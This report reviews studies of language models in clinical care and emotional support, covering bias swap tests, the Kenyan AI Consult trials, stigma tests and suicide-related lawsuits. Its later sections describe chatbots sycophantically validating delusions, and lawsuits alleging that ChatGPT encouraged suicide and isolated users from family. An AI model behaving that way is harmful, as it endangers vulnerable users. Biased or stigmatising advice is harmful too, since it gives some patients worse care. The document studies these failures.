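Health workers use language models to write up consultations, suggest diagnoses, check treatment plans and judge how urgent a case is. Some patients ask chatbots for the same advice. As in hiring, most of the evidence of bias comes from swap tests, and most of the evidence of benefit comes from studies in working institutions. Medical researchers can telephone patients two weeks later to ask whether they got better, whereas employers lose track of the people they reject.

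### The same symptoms in a different patient

In April 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a large swap test of medical advice in *Nature Medicine*. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a release from Mount Sinai, the New York medical school that led the work, the researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases and repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds, leaving the clinical details unchanged. The models recommended how urgently to see the patient, whether to order more tests, how to treat the patient and whether to assess the patient's mental health. They made more than 1.7 million recommendations in total.

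UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary for clinicians, reports that the models recommended advanced scans, such as CT or MRI, more often for patients described as high-income, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

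The widest reported gap was in mental health assessments, which the models recommended six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. Accounts of the study differ on what this rate was compared with. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a scholarly article, compares it with the rate for other groups, while the trade publication TechTarget compares it with what was clinically indicated. If TechTarget is right, most of the recommended assessments were unnecessary as well as unequal.

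A medical swap test is harder to interpret than a résumé test, because a patient's circumstances can properly affect care. A doctor may have good reason to admit a homeless patient but send home a patient with the same condition who has housing. But there is no obvious reason for income to determine whether someone needs a scan, and UCSF reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend. More care is not always better, since an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and a patient with chest pain who is referred to a psychiatrist may lose time. Adding an instruction against bias helped in 67% of cases with one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

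Newer models have not consistently done better. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 500 emergency cases, presenting each case once with each of 32 patient labels and once with none. They found no improvement on GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, whatever had brought the patient to hospital. GPT-4o had recommended it in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups.

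A larger test found gaps in the opposite direction. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 100 invented cases of dizziness, each in a neutral version and in 33 versions with different patient descriptions. They asked five questions about each version and repeated each question ten times, which produced 2.04 million answers. Compared with the neutral version, the models recommended mental health referral 12.2 percentage points less often for Black transgender women and 7.7 points less often for homeless patients. They recommended brain scans 4 points more often for patients with low incomes. The differences were largest when the diagnosis was uncertain and shrank when the case notes contained clearer clinical information.

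Researchers have repeatedly found that a social label changes a model's advice, but the direction of the change depends on the model, the complaint and the question, much as it does in hiring. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 test of three Chinese models, also found that biases varied by model and task. One of them, Qwen, gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication. Omar and the senior researcher Eyal Klang worked on all three other tests, so more replication by independent teams would be useful. A hospital also can't rely on results for an older model, since GPT-5 and GPT-4o differed considerably on the same questions.

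None of these tests included a clinician who could reject the advice or a patient who would live with the result.

### A second opinion in the background

The best-documented example of such advice in real use comes from Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year as supervised interns. In January 2025 Penda gave half of these officers a new version of AI Consult, software that checks their electronic notes while the patient is still in the clinic.

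Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the software works. When an officer finishes one part of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, with instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, although the officer can still leave the plan unchanged. An earlier version gave advice only when officers asked for it, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

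The 2025 comparison covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. Korom and colleagues then had 108 physicians rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used it. The physicians scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After a month in which clinicians got used to the tool, those who had it made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis than those without it, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

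These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, there was one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Together, the relative and absolute figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, a worthwhile improvement that still left most of the errors in place.

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Since they did not know which group a visit belonged to, their disagreement would probably make any real difference harder to detect rather than create a false one. They also saw only the notes, which is a more serious limitation. If the tool prompts an officer to write down advice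 that she would have given anyway, the visit gets a better score even though the patient's care is the same.

The gains also depended on management. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed officers how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the comparison group, where the software ran without showing its warnings, the share stayed at about 40%. A clinic that installed the same software without the coaching might see a much smaller benefit.

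OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were among the researchers. When Penda telephoned patients after eight days, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference was also small enough to be due to chance, and about 61% of patients did not respond.

### The trial of treatment failure

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and each patient belonged to the group of the officer who saw them (a cluster-randomised trial). Assigning individual patients would not have worked, because an officer who learned something from the tool during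 one visit could have applied it in a later visit without the tool.

Researchers called the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted a visit as a treatment failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which events met the definition, without knowing which group the patient was in.

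Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 23% lower with the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08, where a ratio below 1 favours the tool. In *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", but that figure is the adjusted estimate, and the tool group actually had eight more failures.

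The figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 8.6% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% of the tool group and 13% of the others. If clinics with sicker patients contributed a larger share of the tool group, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

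| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, yet the total is higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it attended clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their own data, but their main analysis adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. They estimated better results with the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, although the estimate for any one clinic was very uncertain.

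The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is not very reliable. The trial recorded 196 failures, fewer than two per officer, which gives little information for estimating how officers and clinics differ. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other, enough to affect the result when each group had only about 100 failures. The interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so a modest benefit is possible but the trial does not demonstrate it.

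### Why better plans may not produce healthier patients

The same trial did find better notes among officers with the tool. When the family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, these officers had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the note.

The results for specific treatments were less encouraging. Officers with the tool made the right decision about antibiotics (whether to give or withhold them) for 42% of patients with a fever, compared with 46% for officers without it. They diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, compared with 5.5% for officers without the tool, and were no more likely to start treatment. All these differences could have been due to chance, but they suggest that some of the improvement may have been in what officers wrote rather than in what they did.

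Better treatment may have little effect on how patients feel two weeks later. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up without treatment. For example, a patient with a cold will usually recover with or without an unnecessary antibiotic.

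Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. She said she would otherwise have sent him home. If he had gone home and recovered from his cold, his case might well have been counted as a success at a two-week follow-up. Treating high blood pressure also takes years to show its benefit in preventing strokes.

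By a rough calculation, the effect on treatment failure might be small. Suppose the tool prevents a treatment error in 72 of every 1,000 visits, as the 2025 comparison implies, and that one in 20 of those errors would have led to a failure within two weeks. The tool would then prevent three to four failures per 1,000 patients, lowering the rate from 2% to about 1.6%. One in 20 is a guess, but the share would have to be much higher for the trial to have had a good chance of detecting the benefit.

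### How large a trial would have to be

The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The number 1.96 sets the usual standard for significance, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of meeting it if the effect is real. Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients. Agweyu and colleagues increased their sample by half, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, and allowed for losing 10% of patients.

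They planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. With their allowances, the formula gives about 7,700 patients in total, and they set a target of 9,000. Expecting the tool to halve treatment failure was optimistic, because officers were free to ignore its advice. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.55%, which is close to the adjusted estimate, would need about 45,000 patients. Detecting the fall to about 1.6% in the rough calculation above would need about 72,000.

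Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the tool group and 17 in the other. Simulations by Agweyu and colleagues suggest that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000. The team considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and effort, although the model cost only about four cents per patient.

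Errors are common enough that a trial can measure them in a few thousand visits, but their link to health is uncertain. Treatment failure matters directly to patients, but a trial needs tens of thousands of patients to detect a plausible change in it. The Birmingham team also notes that Penda already had regular audits and fairly high standards, so clinics with poorer care might benefit more.

### What officers did with the red warnings

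The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red warning. They rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so. They considered 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 unsafe and inappropriate. The last two groups total 42 pieces of questionable advice, or 4.2%.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Agweyu and colleagues do not report how much sound advice officers ignored, but their totals give a range. Only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or worse, so between 150 and 232 of the pieces that officers ignored completely were sound. That is 16% to 25% of the 918 sound pieces.

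Many more officers followed the advice only in part. The physicians judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, about three times the number of outright rejections, so in at least 484 of those cases the officer must have accepted some or all of the advice. These unjustified responses are one plausible reason good advice did little for patients. Unlike Penda's managers in the 2025 comparison, the trial team added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to learn what it does in routine care.

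The review covers only the problems that the model flagged, so it measures something like precision, not recall. The 2025 comparison provides some evidence on missed problems. Physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the last check of the treatment plan came back green, compared with 54% after a final yellow and 68% after a final red. The colours track quality, but an officer who takes green as confirmation that the plan is right will often be mistaken.

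None of the serious events in the trial appeared to result from the tool, but there were so few that the trial could easily have missed a rare harm.

### Doctors who had examined the patient

Most of the evidence for better decisions at Penda comes from doctors reading patients' notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors who had met the patient would agree with assessments made from notes. In the study, 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, saw 660 patients. After each consultation, the health worker wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments on it and wrote a revised plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so the model's advice could not hurt anyone.

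Afterwards the doctor compared the two plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Together these gave them a standard that did not depend on how well the health worker had written up the visit.

Health workers used the advice to change their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and after 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. The doctors found some error in 64% of the original plans and judged the revised plans better by only about one percentage point, a difference that could have been due to chance. The revised plans omitted slightly fewer medicines and care instructions but included more tests that the doctors considered useless.

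The effects on laboratory testing were mixed too. The model's advice led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests, but to more tests for anaemia and urinary infection, nearly all of them negative. Health workers added a net 27 anaemia tests, of which one was positive. The advice did not significantly improve the match between treatments and the patients who needed them.

Abaluck and colleagues also selected 59 patients whose original plans had looked especially harmful, or whose plans had changed most in quality, and asked academic doctors to judge the plans from the written record. The academic doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans and 16 percentage points fewer in the revised ones. The doctors who had examined the same patients saw an improvement of less than four points, again compatible with chance.

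This result weakens the case that fewer errors in a written record mean better care, including in the Penda comparison. But it does not show that the doctors on site were right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose treatment the academic doctors valued more. The doctors on site may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take the tablets, or they may have given too little weight to the risk of a stroke ten years later. They also failed to order a test for about nine in ten of the patients whom the laboratory found to have anaemia.

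To find out why the advice had helped so little, the researchers used GPT-5 to classify the suggestions, which averaged 3.8 per patient. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, while 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed were helpful by this measure. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing good suggestions, so their review provided little protection against bad ones, as with the biased hiring recommendations.

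Part of the problem was missing information, because a model that sees only the notes cannot account for a symptom that nobody asked about. When the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the symptoms with the doctor's, the model's suggestions about tests improved, but those about prescriptions did not change significantly.

### Patients who ask a chatbot directly

Missing information is likely to be a bigger problem when the user has no medical training. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, University of Oxford, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which members of the public used chatbots to judge symptoms. The models did well when tested alone, but people using the same models did not. *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, published by heise online, also reports that models excel in medical exams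 but that the collaboration fails when real people ask them for advice.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. According to a Nature Asia (2026) press release on the trial, participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbot sometimes generated misleading or incorrect information. An exam question avoids the first problem because someone has already selected the relevant facts, whereas a person with a headache may not know to mention a stiff neck.

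Incorrect information can be worse than missing information. When Omar and colleagues inserted one invented medical detail into each case, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs. Adding a single instruction reduced the rate to under 8%, so developers can fix some of the problem themselves. It is harder for them to supply facts that a user leaves out, although a chatbot could ask more questions.

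Bean and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for direct patient care, and that neither standard tests nor simulated patients had predicted the difficulties. Newer models may ask better questions, but establishing that would take another trial with real users rather than a higher exam score.

### Whether everyone benefits

To learn whether a tool with biased advice still helps the groups it disadvantages, researchers would have to measure its benefit separately for each group. Studies so far have not done this, though separate studies have found bias and benefit in the same model. GPT-4o, for example, changed its advice in response to social labels in the 2025 swap test, and its advice improved clinicians' notes when they used it through AI Consult.

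The swap test's findings don't apply directly to Penda. The test explicitly labelled patients by race, income or sexuality, whereas Penda removed names and other identifying details before sending notes to the model. Clinicians could also reject the model's advice. But the notes can still contain clues to a patient's circumstances, and clinicians could follow suggestions more readily for some patients than for others.

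Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the tool's effect on treatment failure differed between children and adults. They also compared patients by condition and time of visit, but did not plan comparisons by sex, income or ethnicity. In the 2025 comparison, Korom and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether the patient had insurance or paid cash, a rough indicator of income. This adjustment makes the overall estimate fairer, but it does not show whether patients who paid cash benefited as much as those with insurance. Abaluck and colleagues give their main results for all patients together.

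Measuring such differences through health outcomes would take an even larger trial. If the benefit differs between two equal-sized groups by as much as the average benefit, detecting that difference takes about four times as many patients as detecting the average. At Penda, that could mean 180,000 patients instead of 45,000.

Studying errors would cost less because they are much more common. Penda already has physicians' ratings for thousands of visits, along with each patient's sex and method of payment, so researchers could compare the reduction in errors between groups. They could also run a swap test on AI Consult by changing the patient's description in stored notes and recording whether the alert's colour changes.

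## Chatbots used for emotional support

Some people turn to chatbots because they are lonely, frightened or thinking about suicide and want to talk. Most use general products such as ChatGPT, whose developers did not build or test them as treatment. Fewer use chatbots made for therapy or companionship.

Many of them have no therapist. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, report that only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it. They also describe a survey of American adults who used language models and had a diagnosed mental health condition. Almost half had turned to a model for support. More than half of that group found it helpful, while 9% reported dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies. On Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, a bot named "Licensed CBT Therapist" had accumulated nearly 20 million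 chats, although no chatbot holds a therapist's licence. (CBT, or cognitive behavioural therapy, is a talking treatment in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts.)

The harms and benefits of chatbots used for emotional support are harder to judge than those of screening software. An employer that drops the software still has recruiters, but for many people in distress, the alternative to a chatbot is no professional help.

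### What OpenAI's figures count

The largest body of data comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated the percentage of weekly users whose conversations showed certain signs. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* multiplied two of these percentages by the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that the number of users had passed 900 million by February 2026 but gave no new percentages, so the last column below assumes that the old ones still held.

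| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 1,350,000 |

The rows can't be added together because some users show more than one sign. A weekly figure also can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total, because many of the same people may return in other weeks.

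The counts are also less certain than they look because the base rate is so low, as OpenAI acknowledges. If a detector finds 80% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning and flags 1.2 million of 800 million users, the true number showing such signs could still vary widely depending on the detector's false-positive rate.

| | False-positive rate 0.01% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
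| Users flagged | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 1,120,000 | 400,000 |
| Users who really show the signs | 1,400,000 | 500,000 |

Both detectors wrongly flag at most 0.1% of the users they should clear, yet the true number is almost three times as large in one case as in the other. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but its announcement gives no error rates. The company warns that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve.

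Even a perfect count of users who express distress or suicidal plans would not show how the chatbot affected them. A man who was planning suicide before he opened ChatGPT would be counted whether he felt better, worse or the same after the conversation. Distress is common, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will record a great deal of it. OpenAI could measure the effect of a new version by giving it first to randomly chosen users, then asking them and users of the old version how they are a month later.

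### Small effects on a very large number of people

The size of the user base also makes serious effects hard to see. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect on anyone. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. Either change would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between years, and nobody has a complete record of which users died.

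Many deaths would occur among users anyway, so it is a mistake to infer from the number of deaths alone that a chatbot is dangerous, as some people do. It is also a mistake to infer from the rarity of bad conversations that the danger is minor, as others do. If 1% of the replies to 1.2 million suicidal users a week were harmful, and each user received only one reply, 12,000 people a week would receive a harmful one.

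### Testing for stigma

Researchers can infer little about cause from the totals, so they have tested how models respond to people with mental illness. Moore and colleagues, a team led from Stanford, began with stigma, which in human clinicians leads to worse care and wrong diagnoses. They took short descriptions of invented people from an American public survey. Each person had signs of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, or only ordinary troubles. The researchers varied race, gender and education, which gave 72 descriptions, and asked each model 14 questions about each one. They asked, for example, whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person and whether the person was likely to be violent.

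GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time on the main questions, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 did so 75% of the time. No model showed stigma towards people with ordinary troubles, but most showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. Larger models were not consistently better. The researchers had given every model instructions based on clinical guidelines, including one not to stigmatise, so a careless prompt alone does not explain the results.

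One of the survey questions, however, was about letting the person marry into the family, which isn't part of a therapist's job. A model might give a cold answer about a stranger in a survey and still treat a user with schizophrenia well. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not match behaviour, and that multiple-choice questions are a limited format.

Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, repeated the test on eight models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.5. They added four conditions, among them bipolar disorder and eating disorders, and had the models write out their reasoning before answering. They found substantially more stigma in the reasoning than in the answers. One model said it would accept a woman with depression into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that a lasting condition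 would be a good reason to reject her. In hiring, by contrast, the reasoning appeared unbiased while the decisions were biased. Checking only the reasoning or only the answer can therefore miss a problem.

The size of the difference depends on what counts as stigma. Two clinical experts helped set a five-point scale, and Sankar and colleagues counted any passage that scored 2 ("low stigma") or higher as stigma. Sankar and colleagues all work for BetterHelp, a company that sells therapy with human therapists and so has a commercial interest in how chatbots compare. They found no effect of race or gender, and no model described mental illness as a moral failing or hopeless.

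### Testing replies to people in crisis

Moore and colleagues' other experiment was closer to actual use. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessive and compulsive behaviour. Each message had a reply that clinical guidelines would rule out. In one, a user mentioned a personal loss and then asked for information that a suicidal person could misuse, and a model failed if it supplied it. The models did slightly better when the researchers made the conversation more realistic by inserting the messages into transcripts of real therapy sessions.

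GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time overall. Almost all their replies on mania were appropriate, as were around 80% of those on suicidal thoughts. On delusions, GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately only about 45% of the time. Sixteen human therapists who answered the same messages replied appropriately 93% of the time. Five commercial chatbots that people could use for therapy did worse than GPT-4o, at around 50%, though these figures are rough because each bot gave only ten replies.

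In one of the messages about delusions, the user was sure he was dead and puzzled that others treated him normally. None of the language models told him he was alive. Noni, a bot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, sympathised with his "difficult feelings after passing away". The researchers' marking gave no credit for asking a question before contradicting the user, as a therapist might reasonably do, but human therapists marked the same way nearly always passed. People with delusions got worse service than other users, which is a quality-of-service harm to a group especially likely to act on a bad answer.

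These models are now old, and OpenAI reports much better results for an October 2025 version of GPT-5, which it trained with help from more than 170 clinicians. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader judged 91% of its replies to meet the company's standards, up from 77% for the August version. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from the new version than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic, although any two clinicians rating the same reply agreed only 71–77% of the time.

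OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% failure rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. If it chose some of them because earlier models had failed on them, the comparison would also exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI also set the standard, built the grader and published the results. The replies probably did improve, but as with the better clinical notes in Kenya, that doesn't establish that people were better off. Nobody followed the users to find out whether they were any safer.

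### Why agreement can be dangerous

Moore and colleagues attribute the failures in responding to delusions largely to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Training on human ratings encourages it because people tend to like being agreed with. Sycophantic comments on a cover letter lead to a worse letter, but therapy depends more heavily on disagreement. Under the clinical guidelines the team reviewed, therapists should challenge a client's thinking where appropriate and not go along with delusions.

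A man who suspects that his neighbours are watching him might tell a chatbot that the same car has parked outside twice. If it replies that this does sound unusual, he seems to have an independent opinion in his favour. His next message might mention the car again, along with a noise on the phone line. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation, which by now consists mainly of reasons to believe he is being watched, so it becomes more likely to agree. A friend might change the subject, lose patience or phone his sister, but the chatbot is available all night and will keep replying for as long as he writes.

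A chatbot's agreement can worsen a suicidal crisis in a similar way. People considering suicide are often ambivalent, and a good listener looks for the part of them that wants to live. A reply that only reflects their hopelessness may sound kind, but it leaves out the reasons to doubt it. If the reply also suggests that the chatbot understands them better than their family does, they may stop talking to the people who could intervene.

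Moore and colleagues showed that models will validate a delusion in a single reply. The evidence that the belief then hardens and the person withdraws comes mainly from clinical reasoning and individual cases, because a trial would be unethical. OpenAI evidently considers the risk real, because it now instructs its models to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to distress. It also tests them on long conversations, where its safeguards had been weaker, and reports that its latest models remained reliable more than 95% of the time on a difficult set of these.

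### The lawsuits

Families began taking such cases to court in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and rejected the argument that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no jury considered whether the chatbot was to blame.

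Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT became his suicide coach and isolated him from the people he loved. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and people he trusted more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company added that the family had quoted selected parts of his chats, and that its response to the lawsuit included difficult facts about his mental health and circumstances. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and discourage someone from using it in the next. Readers can therefore conclude little from the number of referrals without the rest of the conversation.

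A San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped the Raine case with 11 other Californian suits in an order of 3 February, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Five of the eight cases in the original request for grouping concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that ChatGPT is a defective product, citing its memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to affirm what users feel. They also say that OpenAI tested it too little and gave no adequate warning. In August 2026 the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT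 product liability cases* (2026).

Other suits are proceeding separately. The estate of a man who killed his mother and himself claims that ChatGPT drove him to do so, and a federal judge allowed the case to continue in April 2026, according to the court record in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). In June a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide, The Straits Times reported in *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In July a Californian man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

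The claims widened again in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new suits in two days, eight of them by state attorneys general. Tech Justice Law (2026), which brought one of the private suits, says it concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when it had no basis for saying so. A state could probably win on that claim without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

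The families' cases depend on whether the chatbot caused the harm. Chat logs can show in detail what a person read in his last weeks, which a survey or research trial would never capture, but not what he would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment until the facts come out in court. It has also introduced parental controls and a trusted contact option for adults. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that an adult can name someone for the company to alert if the adult discusses self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern.

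### The Therabot trial

The main evidence that a chatbot can treat mental illness comes from Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built by further training a language model on therapy dialogues they had selected. They published a randomised trial of it in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, they used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 received Therabot for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list.

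*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reported that symptoms of all three conditions studied improved more in people using the chatbot Therabot than in those on a waiting list. Participants also said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a professional, according to *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (Dartmouth, 2025). The most quoted result is an average fall of 51% in symptoms of depression, which appears, for example, in the company blog post *AI Therapist Reduced Depression Symptoms by 51%* (Nearby, 2026).

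That percentage comes from comparing the same people before and after, so it overstates how much the chatbot helped. People tend to answer an advertisement about depression when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. If average scores fell from 16 to 8 with a chatbot and from 16 to 12 on a waiting list, the chatbot could account for at most four of the eight points.

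Even the difference between the groups probably overstates Therabot's benefit. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Those with the chatbot had a reason to expect improvement and received daily prompts to use it. The others were put on a waiting list, which can be discouraging and may lead people to put off looking for help elsewhere. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of Therabot's conversation from the effects of attention and hope. A comparison with a mood diary that sent the same daily prompts would have separated them better.

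The trial also tested a closely supervised service. Moore and colleagues point out that the Dartmouth team excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. A separate model checked whether users were in crisis, and clinicians read every message Therabot sent so they could correct false medical advice or respond to danger. General chatbots have none of these safeguards. The result applies to Therabot under supervision, and nobody yet knows how much of the benefit or safety would remain without it.

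With only 106 users, the trial could also have missed a serious harm to as many as one user in 100.

### Companionship and loneliness

Other trials have studied people who were not seeking treatment. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session than before it, and on most days less lonely than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, perhaps because the study itself gave people something to do. The researchers analysed only those who completed all seven days, which may have left out people who disliked the experience. A week-long trial also cannot show whether people who feel better after each chat have fewer friends a year later.

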